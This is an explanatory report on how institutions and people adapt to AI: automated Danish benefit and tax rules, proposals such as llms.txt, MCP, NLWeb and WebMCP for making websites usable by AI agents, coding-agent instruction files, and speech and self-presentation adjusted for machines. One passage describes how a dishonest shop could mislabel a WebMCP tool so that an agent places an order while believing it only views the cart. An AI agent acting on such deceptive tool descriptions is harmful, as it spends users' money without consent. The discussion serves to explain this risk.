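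By the definitions used here, most of these limits are restrictions, because they bind the model. But the case workers' jobs also changed, since they now checked the model's output and helped retrain it. Asatiani and colleagues relied on interviews, documents and the field notes of a co-author whose doctoral work the authority partly funded, so their study is better evidence of how staff controlled the models than of how often the models were wrong. They also couldn't follow the long-term effects. They advise organizations to look hard for an explainable model before putting limits around one they can't explain.

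### People whose circumstances fit no box

Under the agency's guidance, lawmakers can write objective criteria for common cases and leave a "residual group" of unusual ones to human judgment. This works if the system correctly identifies who belongs in that group. If it wrongly classifies someone as an ordinary case, that person never reaches the official who could have noticed the difference.

*Digital-ready legislation in Denmark*, by Røhl, Plesner and Motzfeldt, uses Denmark's early pension as its case. Politicians wanted the pension to help people worn out by long working lives, but a simple count of years in the labor market can miss some of them. Under the original rules, people with 42 years by the age of 61 could retire one year early, and those with 44 years could retire three years early. A roofer with 41 years and ruined knees got nothing from this pension, while a healthy office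 manager with 44 years got the full three years. The roofer could still apply for another pension that depends on an assessment of his ability to work, so the count hadn't removed the need for judgment.

Property owners had less protection in Gøtze's study of Danish property taxes. In 2023, the tax authorities began sending the country's roughly 2.3 million property owners preliminary property values from a new digital system. Many of the values were plainly wrong. Owners had to wait for the final value before they could appeal, even though the preliminary one could affect their taxes. The valuation agency could choose to reopen a case, but owners had no right to make it do so. It was also unclear whether an owner who later won would get back everything they had overpaid.

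Suppose a house has a damp cellar that the owner knows about but no register records. An early appeal would be the easiest way to correct the computer's valuation. The state postponed appeals, which shielded the system from many complaints just when it was most likely to be wrong.

A one-time payment in 2020 was better designed. Parliament gave 1,000 kroner to people who had received certain public benefits that April, and an agency used the registers to pay about 2.2 million of them without an application. Anyone who was missed could still apply, including people without a bank account on file for public payments.

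### If a computer can read the letter

A language model can now do much of what the official did with the mother's letter. It can infer that the daughter lives there part of the week and prompt for the number of nights she stays. If the city needed the box only because computers couldn't interpret sentences, it no longer needs it.

However, models that can read ordinary text still seem to benefit from having it prepared for them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier, reorganizing the workspace helped even a newer model complete more of its tasks. That experiment tested agents in office software, not benefit claims, so it can't show whether public offices are giving up forms.

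Besides helping a computer read the information, a form shows the applicant which facts matter, and by signing it she confirms that her answers are true. If a model reads the letter and records two people in the household, the mother should be able to see that entry and correct it before the city relies on it. The city would then show her something very like the old form, already filled in. She would not have to fill it in herself, but she would still need to know what the city means by a household.

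Laws are harder to leave unchanged. A language model could decide whether someone had spent the "majority of the year" in Denmark without a set number of days. But the agency's guidance generally requires strictly objective criteria for automated decisions, so that nobody doubts which facts count and what follows from them. Organizations also still struggle to understand the models they use, a problem that Rinta-Kahila et al. (2025) study in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*. The Business Authority could trust an opaque model to look for signatures because a case worker can see at a glance whether a document has one. Checking a judgment about where someone really lives would take her much longer, and if she has to make that judgment herself each time, the model saves her little work.

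## Is the web being rebuilt for AI agents, and does it help?

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites for a user. Because language models can read websites, a web agent can work with the same pages as everyone else. Suppose a woman asks her agent to order a black desk lamp for under $40. The shop's page has photographs, a menu of colors and a "Buy now" button, which its designers arranged for a person to look at and click.

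Since 2024, companies and researchers have proposed several ways for website owners to make their sites easier for AI agents to use, from a text file that summarizes the site to functions that an agent can call without clicking anything. These accommodations cost far less than a reserved lane on a freeway. In experiments, they have generally made agents faster and cheaper to run. Their effect on how often agents complete tasks correctly varies much more, and some of the largest gains may have other causes.

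### How an agent reads a page

In *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide on Google's site for web developers, Kulikowski and More write that agents can receive a page as a screenshot, as code or as an accessibility tree. A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it, so an agent can use size, color and position as clues. But images are slow and expensive to process, and they leave out whatever isn't on display. If a page sells a lamp and its color menu is closed, for example, the screenshot doesn't show whether the lamp comes in black.

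The page's HTML code usually lists the colors even when the menu is closed. It also shows that a "Buy now" button belongs to this lamp and not the one below it, because the button sits inside the lamp's section of the code. But Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* that the code for one page can exceed a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and companies charge for. They estimate that a 20-step task on such pages could cost about $40, the price of the lamp, with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

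The accessibility tree is much shorter. Browsers build it from the page's code so that screen readers can read the page aloud to blind people. It lists each heading, link, field and button with its role, name and current state. An entry might be "button, Buy now, unavailable". Many agents combine this list with a screenshot.

Agents often make errors when a page looks clear to a person but its code isn't. A developer can make a plain colored box behave like a button, and shoppers will recognize it by its look. But if the code doesn't identify it as a button, an agent that relies on the accessibility tree may not find it. An invisible layer over the button can also hide it from the agent. If an advertisement loads late and pushes the page down, the agent may click where the button used to be. And if an "Added to cart" message vanishes after three seconds, the agent may miss it and add the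 item again.

*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) also describes failures in which an agent has all the information it needs but still chooses the wrong action. A clearer page does little to prevent these failures.

### The case for a separate interface

Lù and colleagues think researchers should design a new kind of interface for agents instead of training agents to cope with pages made for people. When a shop rewrites its site with new software, for example, the page may look the same to customers while the code that the agent receives changes completely. An interface with fixed actions such as "sort by price" would still work after the rewrite.

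A separate interface could also give owners and users more control. The shop could let agents search freely but require the customer's confirmation before a purchase. It could send small pictures instead of a gallery of more than 100 megabytes. On busy days, it could make agents wait in a queue so the site stays fast for people. Lù and colleagues argue for building such interfaces but deliberately offer no prototype, because they want website developers, users and researchers to work out the design together. Their paper therefore does not test whether such an interface would work.

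Their proposal is the opposite of Brad Templeton's rule for driverless cars, which was never to ask the world to change. His rule is less compelling on the web, because a shop can add an interface for agents without changing its pages, whereas a city that reserves a lane for driverless cars takes it from other drivers. But his practical worry still applies, since an agent that needs a special interface is useless at every shop that hasn't built one.

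Kin Lane, who writes about interfaces between programs, objects in *The Web and APIs Weren't Built for Autonomous Agents* (2025) to the premise that nobody built the web for machines. He points out that web standards have long let programs identify themselves, request data in different formats and follow labeled links. He spent years urging companies to describe their services so that other software could discover how to use them. Most declined, because it was quicker and cheaper to have a programmer connect each pair of systems by hand.

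If Lane is right, the main obstacle to a web for agents has been money, and a better design won't remove it. But two things have changed since he made those arguments. A language model can now use an unfamiliar interface by reading its descriptions, so companies no longer have to agree on every name and format in advance. And a shop that agents can't use may now lose sales, which gives its owner a reason to pay for the work.

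### Four ways to describe a site to an agent

The simplest is llms.txt, a text file that a site's owner puts at a standard address on the site. The programmer Jeremy Howard proposed it in 2024. The file starts with the site's name and usually a short summary, followed by lists of links with a note on each. The owner can mark some links as optional for agents that have little room for text. The lamp shop's file might link to its catalog, delivery charges and returns policy. The file helps an agent find and read things but not buy them, and it works only if the agent's makers have the agent look for it.

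The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, lets agents act as well. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI assistants to other software. The shop runs a program called a server, and the assistant requests a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and a set of inputs. To find the lamp, the assistant might call a tool named "search_products" with the color "black" and a maximum price of 40. The server would return the matching products as data, without the assistant opening the shop's page.

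MCP standardizes how programs exchange these messages but lets each company design its own tools. Lù and colleagues give the example of GitHub and GitLab, two services that store programmers' code. GitHub's tool for fetching a file takes the names of the owner and the project, while GitLab's equivalent may take a project number. A model can usually handle such differences, but it has more to read and more chances to make a mistake.

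NLWeb, which Microsoft announced in 2025, reduces the differences between sites. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) describes a setup in which every NLWeb site offers the same tool, "ask", which accepts a query in ordinary language, such as "desk lamps under $40". The site runs its own search and returns the results in the vocabulary of schema.org, a shared set of labels for things like products and prices, so an agent comparing four shops finds the price under the same label in each.

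WebMCP borrows MCP's idea of a tool but puts the tools in the web page. *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide, explains the process. When the page opens, its code registers each tool with the browser, giving a name, a description, the inputs and a function to run. The agent gets the list from the browser and requests a call. The browser runs the function inside the page and returns the result to the agent. On a shopping site, this means the function can use the customer's existing login and cart, which the shop would have to rebuild separately for an ordinary MCP server.

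WebMCP also has a simpler version for pages that already have a form. According to InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome*, the developer adds a name and a description to the form's code, and the agent can then fill in the form as a tool. Developers can also mark a tool as read-only, which helps the agent decide whether it needs to ask the user for permission.

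The agent has to take these labels on trust. A dishonest shop could describe a tool as showing the cart when it really places an order. *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, on hidde.blog, reports that Apple's WebKit team, which develops Safari's browser engine, quotes WebMCP's specification as offering "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". Honest shops can cause problems too. InfoQ gives the example of a refund tool that still works after the refund policy behind it has gone out of date, so the agent issues the wrong refund without any error message.

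### Where WebMCP stands

WebMCP is still a proposal. Microsoft and Google are developing it together in the Web Machine Learning Community Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web (Brosset, 2026, *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps*). The group's draft, *WebMCP*, states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one.

Companies are already testing and adopting WebMCP. Chrome opened a public trial in June with version 149 of the browser (Chrome for Developers, 2026) and planned to run it through version 156 (Chromium, *Intent to Experiment*, 2026). Microsoft's Edge has also run a trial. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products by August, and the guide's table from early November lists ChatGPT's desktop app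 as supporting it. A Shopify developer said the tools on its merchants' storefronts let agents search the catalog, manage orders and look up store policies. One company can add tools to many shops at once, which lowers the cost for each.

The trial's usage figures appear in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the record of a review by the consortium's Technical Architecture Group. In August, a Google engineer reported about 172 million registrations of tools written as functions and only about 20,000 of tools based on forms. Minutes from three days earlier list a couple of million registrations for form-based tools, so the exact ratio is doubtful. Pages typically register their tools again each time they load, so the totals depend heavily on site traffic and don't show how often agents used the tools.

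Other browser makers are less keen. The Safari team formally opposed WebMCP in June 2026, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was still negotiating changes in October. The architecture group had not finished its review by October 26. Its members saw value in the proposal but worried about a "web for agents", with functions that people couldn't reach by the usual means.

### Shopping in four simulated stores

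Steiner and colleagues built four simulated electronics stores with 4,421 offers to compare ways for agents to shop. They wrote agents that used ordinary pages, MCP or NLWeb, and another that used a search engine containing only text copied in advance from all the ordinary pages. Each agent attempted the same 91 tasks with four models from 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

Many tasks required the agent to find every matching offer across the four stores, so an answer could be partly right. Steiner and colleagues scored these answers with F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of returned offers that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of matching offers that the agent found: F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If four offers match and the agent returns five, of which three are correct, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75, and its F1 is 0.67.

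That is also the average score for the agents on ordinary pages. The others averaged between 0.75 and 0.77 and were faster, taking 50 to 62 seconds per task instead of 291. They also used fewer tokens, 47,000 to 140,000 instead of 241,000. The agents on ordinary pages needed about 23 steps per task, because even a simple search meant opening the store, finding the search box, filling it in and reading the results.

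The gains in accuracy depended on the kind of task:

| Task | Ordinary pages | Search of copied pages | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a specific product | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Meet a vague request | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Find the cheapest offer | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Fill a cart or check out | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

One vague request was for compact keyboards best suited to working remotely with a laptop. No interface can determine which keyboards fit that description, and better access to the catalog hardly helped. When agents using NLWeb missed a correct product, they had usually received it in their results.

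The best combination was GPT-5 with the search engine, which scored 0.87. This is some evidence against the idea that stores must build something new, because the search engine worked from pages made for people, though the stores did have to let it copy them. To buy something, however, this agent called functions that the researchers had written for it instead of clicking through the checkout. The result is therefore better evidence that stores can leave their product pages alone than that they can leave their checkouts alone.

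The comparison changed the search method as well as the interface. Agents on ordinary pages relied on each store's own search box, while the other agents used a newer kind of search that compares the meaning of a query with the meaning of each product's text. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better search, which a store could also offer human customers through its ordinary search box.

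### More information or a better format?

Elnaffar and Rashidi report a much larger gain, but the same problem is more serious in their experiment. They built two versions of a shopping site, one ordinary and one designed for agents, with the same products, prices and stock. Three browser agents, running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, tried five tasks ten times each on both versions. They fully succeeded in 134 of 150 runs (89.3 percent) on the version for agents and 74 of 150 (49.3 percent) on the ordinary one.

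The improved site had clearer labels on its controls and offered its product data in separate files. It also had pages of evidence, dates showing how current the information was, and clearer descriptions of what each product was for. An agent that has to choose a lamp for reading will do better on a site that says which lamps suit reading, and so will a person. Elnaffar and Rashidi didn't test the changes separately, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the format and how much from the extra information.

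Many of the failures on the ordinary site were also mild. In 43 runs, the agent achieved the main goal but left something out, compared with 3 runs on the improved site. If those runs count as successes, the success rate is 78 percent on the ordinary site and 91.3 percent on the improved one, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to about 13. For Grok 4 Fast, it shrinks to 4 points. Incomplete answers matter when someone is about to spend money, but they are a different problem from agents being unable to use the site.

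The 300 runs repeat the same five tasks, with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible, so they are weaker evidence than 300 separate tasks would be. On two of the five tasks, checking the store's policies and choosing a product that met several conditions, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

### Repairing the page that people use

A developer can also fix the ordinary page without adding anything that only agents can use. *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) presents Affora, a set of components and rules for doing this. Gao first compared sixty common page elements, such as menus and date pickers, in plain HTML and in eight popular libraries of ready-made parts. On the same tasks, agents succeeded 91 percent of the time with plain HTML and between 68 and 87 percent with the libraries.

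Gao then repaired faulty elements in stages. Giving controls their proper roles and names raised the success rate from 43 to 67 percent. Keeping the available choices and the current state in the code at all times, instead of only while a menu was open, raised it to 90 percent. The page's appearance mattered very little. Agents that read the code completed 99.5 percent of tasks across sixteen visual themes, so a shop can apparently be made easier for agents to use without looking worse.

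Those elements had known faults, and the effects were much less consistent on sites other people had built. Success went from 79 to 81 percent on one dashboard and from 72 to 71 percent on a customer-management program. Repairs helped most where a fault matched one of Gao's rules. In one administrative program, some menus had labels that didn't indicate their contents, and success on tasks that used those menus rose from 23 to 64 percent. On a test site called WebShop, success stayed at 8 percent with the published rules because they didn't cover how the site hid its option buttons. Success rose to 68 percent when Gao added a rule for that.

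Written instructions can sometimes work as well as repairing a page. On one set of tasks, agents succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts with the original pages and in all 60 with the repaired ones. They also succeeded in all 60 when Gao gave them the original pages and a file of instructions. This is encouraging for simple measures like llms.txt, although Gao didn't test llms.txt. Somebody also has to update such a file whenever the page changes.

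### Do better agents still need the help?

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may be able to handle faults that cause smaller models to fail. Gao tested small and mid-tier models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Luna, and the other two studies used models from 2025.

In Steiner and colleagues' tests, the newer model did better on ordinary pages for some tasks and worse for others. On vague requests, GPT-4.1 scored 0.49 on ordinary pages and GPT-5 scored 0.78. GPT-5 scored lower with MCP (0.65) and NLWeb (0.72), so for these requests the better model helped more than either interface. On cart and checkout tasks, GPT-4.1 completed every one on ordinary pages, while GPT-5 scored 0.64 there and 0.98 when it could call functions.

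AI models have quickly improved at general computer use. On OSWorld, a test of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, the best model completed about 12 percent of tasks in 2024, while people completed about 72 percent. In September 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 61.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an updated version of the test.

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests agents on harder work, using real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

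Nobody rewrote those projects to suit AI, so the sixteenfold rise is strong evidence that AI systems can improve a great deal without accommodation. It is weaker evidence about websites, because the index measures the quality of finished work, not how well an agent gets through a checkout. It also doesn't show what the same agents could have done with projects prepared for them. Even the best agent still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

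Better agents are also still slower on pages made for people. In the simulated stores, GPT-5 took almost nine minutes per task on ordinary pages and one to two minutes by the other routes. A faster model would shorten both times, but an agent that works through pages must still load each one, read it, act and read it again. But cheaper models shrink the saving on each purchase, as they did in Li and colleagues' office workspace, so a shop with few agent visitors may have no financial reason to add tools.

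### What agents share with disabled users

Many of the repairs that help agents also help people who use screen readers. A blind customer can't tell from a box's color that it is a button, so she needs the code to include each control's name and state, just as an agent does. Kulikowski and More go further, claiming that everything they recommend for agents makes sites better for people. That is plausible for proper buttons, labels and stable layouts, but less so for the WebMCP tools on their list, which people can't use directly.

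The Safari team's main objection to separate tools for agents is that an agent working for someone "is, in effect, assistive technology" and should use a site as that person would (quoted in Grigsby, 2026, *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*). If an agent can't use a page, the team wants developers to fix the page's shared code, which would also help people who use screen readers. Some members of the W3C's architecture group fear that an online shop with good tools for agents will have less reason to fix that code.

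WebMCP's supporters doubt that better pages would be enough. They argue that a shop has too many possible actions for a standard to define a label for each in advance. They also point out that Mac programs are known for being accessible, yet Apple's assistant Siri operates them through functions that developers have written for it, much like WebMCP's tools. This is a good reason to think that functions are useful to agents, but it doesn't answer the worry about neglected pages, because a shop could quickly add a checkout function and still leave the broken button unfixed.

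The two groups' needs can also conflict. Developers have begun to put text for agents into the labels that screen readers read aloud, so a blind shopper may have to listen to instructions written for software. For this reason, members of the consortium's accessibility group discussed in July 2026 whether to ask that WebMCP's information stay out of the accessibility tree, according to W3C's *APA Weekly Teleconference* (2026). One member also asked whether people would be told about functions that only an agent can reach. Someone who keeps agents switched off for privacy might never learn that a site could do what she needs.

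Agents may nonetheless help some disabled people more than a better page would. A person who struggles with the calendar on an airline's site could ask an agent to book the flight instead. Gao's study tested no human users, so it can't show how well this works or whether the repaired pages are easier for people to use.

### Why some sites keep agents out

Some site owners would rather not have agents visit at all. An agent that reads a recipe doesn't look at the advertisements that fund it, but the site still pays to send the page. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni of Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, reports that much of the traffic from even well-behaved bots consists of fetching pages that haven't changed. Cloudflare sells tools for managing bots, so it has an interest in the problem, but the point about lost advertising income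 doesn't depend on its data.

A more capable agent doesn't solve this and can make it worse. Many sites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles that visitors solve to prove they are human. Lù and colleagues observe that these puzzles have become harder as agents have learned to solve them, which shuts out some human visitors. A person with poor sight may fail a test that an agent passes, and even people who don't use agents end up doing extra work because of them.

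Cloudflare's writers favor letting site owners choose which agents to admit and on what terms. In one scheme, an agent proves its identity with a cryptographic signature, and in another it pays a small fee, perhaps a fraction of a cent for a recipe. Lù and colleagues add that robots.txt, the file that usually holds a site's instructions to bots, can't separate an agent that assists a disabled person from one that copies pages in bulk. A signature would help if the two agents came from different companies. But a blind woman's shopping agent would probably carry the same signature as those of the agent company's other customers, so a shop that blocked that signature because the agents ignore advertisements would block hers too.

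## How do people change their homes, speech and writing for AI?

People who adapt to AI at home or at work rarely keep track of what this takes, whereas a shop that adds tools for AI agents to its website can add up the expense. They move a chair, repeat a sentence more slowly or cut a gloomy word from a report. Some do it for convenience, some because a system won't understand them otherwise, and some because they expect it to evaluate them. The reason affects who benefits and how easily a person can refuse.

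### Making room for a robot vacuum

The Roomba is a robot vacuum cleaner that iRobot launched in 2002. Early models bumped into furniture and then tried another direction. For *Service Robots in the Domestic Environment* (2006), Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo gave families Roombas and studied how they used them. The families changed their cleaning habits and rearranged their rooms. Forlizzi and DiSalvo concluded that homes and robots should ideally adapt to each other.

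A year later, *My Roomba Is Rambo* (Sung, Guo and colleagues, 2007) reported on interviews with 30 people who had bought their own Roombas. Twenty-seven had altered their homes for the robot, a practice known as "Roombarization". They lifted cables off the floor and moved furniture that trapped it. One owner taped down a carpet's tassels before every run, another threw away a shag rug, and a third bought a new refrigerator with enough space underneath for the robot. Some made changes before the robot arrived.

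The Roomba didn't save these owners time, because cleaning took longer than with an ordinary vacuum and they had to free the robot from under chairs and clean its brushes. But they liked having cleaner floors, and many enjoyed watching it work. One father said his children now picked up their toys before bed and that the robot was "forcing us to be neater people".

Sung and colleagues recruited their interviewees from an online forum for Roomba fans, choosing people who had already expressed an attachment to the robot. The figure of 27 in 30 is therefore weak evidence about ordinary buyers, some of whom presumably stopped using theirs. It does show how much work people will willingly do for a machine they like. These owners chose the robot, made the changes themselves and got the clean floor. Some later robot vacuums can recognize cables and steer around them, so their owners have less to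 pick up.

### Writing instructions for coding agents

Programmers now do similar work for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software. A new colleague gradually learns how a project's members test their code and name their files. An agent often starts each session without this information, so programmers write it down in a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads first.

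Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects in October 2026 for files of instructions to AI coding agents. He found them in 26.3 percent of the projects, and in 59.6 percent of the 89 most popular. The typical project with such files had about 800 words of instructions, mostly on things like code style, building the software and how the agent should work. In an earlier sample, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, found instructions on testing in 75.9 percent of files but on security in only 14.8 percent.

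Controlled tests have found that instruction files have little effect on how often coding agents succeed. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The agents solved 2.4 percentage points more tasks with the files than without them, which could be chance, and cost up to 19 percent more to run. When the agents used files they had written themselves, the success rate fell by 2 points, which could also be chance, and costs rose by 23 percent.

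The agents followed the files. When a file mentioned a software tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. The instructions changed how the agents worked but did not give them what they needed to solve the harder tasks.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer models. Claude Code passed 55.6 percent of its runs with the full file and 53.3 percent without it, while OpenAI's Codex passed 56.9 percent with it and 58.8 percent without. Khatri found that in the near misses, the agents had mostly failed at the programming itself, not because they lacked information about the project. The study used only 17 tasks, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Khatri calculated that it had a 57 percent chance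 of detecting even a 30-point effect.

In one of Khatri's projects, a simple warning in the file that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes does seem to have helped. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished in about three-quarters of the time. This comes from only five tasks, but the effect makes sense, because without the warning the agent had no way to find out how slow the tests were until it had run them.

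Programmers may also want code that the next person can easily understand, which these tests don't measure. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, studied open-source projects that had adopted coding agents as their first AI tool. Code complexity rose by 53 percent in projects without instruction files or similar settings for their AI tools, and by 27 percent in projects with them. But teams chose whether to use these files, and those that write down their rules may also review code more carefully. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say that this could explain part of the difference.

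The files need upkeep too. In Zarzycki's census, programmers had edited 81.8 percent of the instruction sets after creating them. But in company projects, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that 73.8 percent of the files that configured AI tools had never changed. Since agents tend to follow the instructions in these files, an outdated instruction could be worse than none.

### Speaking so that the software understands

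Developers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*, where *S* is the number of words the software gets wrong, *D* the number it leaves out, *I* the number it adds, and *N* the number the person said. If a woman says "remind me to call Keisha at nine" and the software writes "remind me to call Kesha nine", it makes two errors in seven words, or 29 percent.

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and found an average error rate of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites that result and adds tests of four commercial systems from 2022. Their average error rates were 20 percent for Black speakers, 15 for white speakers, 23 for Chicano speakers and 21 for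 members of the Yakama Nation. Each group had only four speakers, who read from a word list.

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked what Black Americans did about such errors. For two weeks, 30 people recorded videos and answered questions about their use of voice technology. All but two said they had changed how they spoke to get better results, for example by speaking more clearly or avoiding slang. Having to do this bothered 20 of them and made five self-conscious. One young woman said it didn't feel inclusive "when I have to change how I speak and who I am".

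As with the Roomba owners, the high figure partly reflects who took part. Mengesha and colleagues recruited only people who already believed that the way they spoke caused errors. The study also had no white participants for comparison, and almost everyone slows down for a machine that has misheard them. Of the 28 people who answered a question about the cause, 15 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology didn't understand people of their racial group, and nine disagreed. The diaries are therefore good evidence of what this adjustment is like, but they can't show how much more Black users adjust their speech than white users do.

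A larger study found the same behavior in other communities. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 regular users of voice technology between 2023 and 2025. They were mainly Black speakers in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Hispanic speakers in Miami Beach, and Native American speakers in Tucson. Most said they constantly had to adjust to make the technology work. They switched to another variety of English, pronounced words with exaggerated care and tried to keep their tempers. Many knew the software hadn't been designed for people like them but still felt the failure was their own.

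Palm's customers could learn its Graffiti alphabet from a chart, but these speakers have to find out by trial and error which sounds to change. What works on one device may fail on the next.

People could often type instead of adapting their speech, as one of Mengesha's participants pointed out after correcting a badly garbled message. Adapting is closer to a necessity for someone who is driving, can't see the screen well, or has reached a telephone line that accepts only spoken answers. Surveys of regular users also leave out people who stopped because the effort was too great. Liang and Wassink cite a finding that about 76 percent of those who consider the work and worry of using voice assistants excessive never go back to them.

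### Error rates by dialect in 2025 and 2026

If speech recognition now worked equally well for everyone, these studies would be history. The software has improved a great deal, but the improvement has been uneven. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared word error rates by ethnicity across models that anyone can download, including these:

| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Ratio |
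|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 1.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 1.1 |
| Granite-speech-3.3-2b | 10.0% | 13.4% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 3.0 |

Whisper, from OpenAI, is almost equally accurate for white and Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR, a newer model from Alibaba, makes 70 percent fewer errors than Whisper for white speakers and 17 percent fewer for Black speakers. In 20-word messages, it gets about one word wrong per two messages from white speakers and almost two words wrong per message from Black speakers. Black users still have reason to prefer it to Whisper, but they still have to watch their words or correct the text, while white users can mostly speak as they like.

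Results for accents are similar. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. For each set, they measured the gap in error rates between a standard accent and the accent with the most errors. Averaged over the systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. It shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. Some new systems were far worse than their predecessors on a minority accent, by as much as 65 points, while accuracy on mainstream American English stayed high.

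Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers use. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports on these systems addressed accent variety at all, so a new model could get worse for some speakers without its developers noticing. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), which contains 129 hours of acted customer calls in 14 English accents, would help developers test for this. Recent models with good average scores still did much worse on some of its accents than on others.

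Ordinary conversation is even harder for speech recognition systems. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) tested five systems on conversational African American English and found error rates from 28.5 to 56.4 percent. The systems were small or older models, and the overall figures don't measure a racial gap because they include no white speakers for comparison. The results suggest that people who use such models for dictation will keep adjusting their speech for some time.

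### Writing and presenting oneself for a machine

People speak carefully to a phone so that it will understand them. When a machine is evaluating them, they also want a favorable evaluation.

Companies also have a motive to make their reports to investors easy for software to process. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, first circulated in 2020, Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang studied the annual and quarterly reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission records the IP address behind each download, and an address that downloads many companies' reports in one day probably belongs to a program. By this measure, automated downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Companies that could expect more automated downloads wrote reports that software could process more easily, for example with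 tables that a program can separate from the text.

Companies also changed their wording. Investors' programs often judged a report's tone by counting negative words, at first using a general list made by psychologists at Harvard. That list worked badly for finance, where a word like "liability" is routine. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial reports. Companies with many automated readers then used fewer words from the new list, relative to negative words from the old one. This shift is strong evidence that they were writing for the programs, because a general wish to sound cheerful would have affected both lists and had no reason to begin in 2011.

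A company can accommodate a program that scores its reports by making a table clearer or by replacing "loss" with a milder word. Both changes help the program produce a result, but only the clearer table improves that result, and it helps every other reader too. If the company has lost just as much money, the milder word only makes the program's score less informative.

Job applicants adjust too, though they usually know much less about how AI will assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), by Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse, reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought that AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical, and as less intuitive and emotional, than people who expected a human assessor. They did so because they believed that AI favors analytical traits. The effect weakened when the researchers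 led them to question that belief.

The companies had a published word list to work from, whereas these applicants were adapting to their own assumptions about AI. If an employer used AI to find warm, intuitive people for a nursing home, the best candidates might hide those qualities. The employer could hire the wrong people even if the system scored every answer as intended. Telling applicants what the system looks for would prevent that mistake, but it would also make it easier for them to fake those qualities.

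### When the assessor raises the bar

Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters modeled this problem as a game in *Strategic Classification* (2016). An assessor first publishes a rule for accepting people. Each person then changes what the assessor sees if the benefit of being accepted outweighs the effort or expense of the change. The assessor wants to accept the people who deserved it before they changed anything, so it has to consider how people will react when it chooses the rule.

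Suppose that applicants take a test, that those with an honest score of 70 or more deserve to pass, and that passing is worth 10 units to each of them. A coach can raise anyone's score at a cost of 1 unit per point without making them any better at the job. If the threshold is 70, everyone at 60 or above will climb to it if they need to, counting those who only break even. The assessor now passes a lot of people who don't deserve it, and can stop this by raising the threshold to 80:

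| Honest score | Deserves to pass? | Threshold of 70 | Threshold of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | No | Fails | Fails |
| 65 | No | Pays 5 and passes | Fails |
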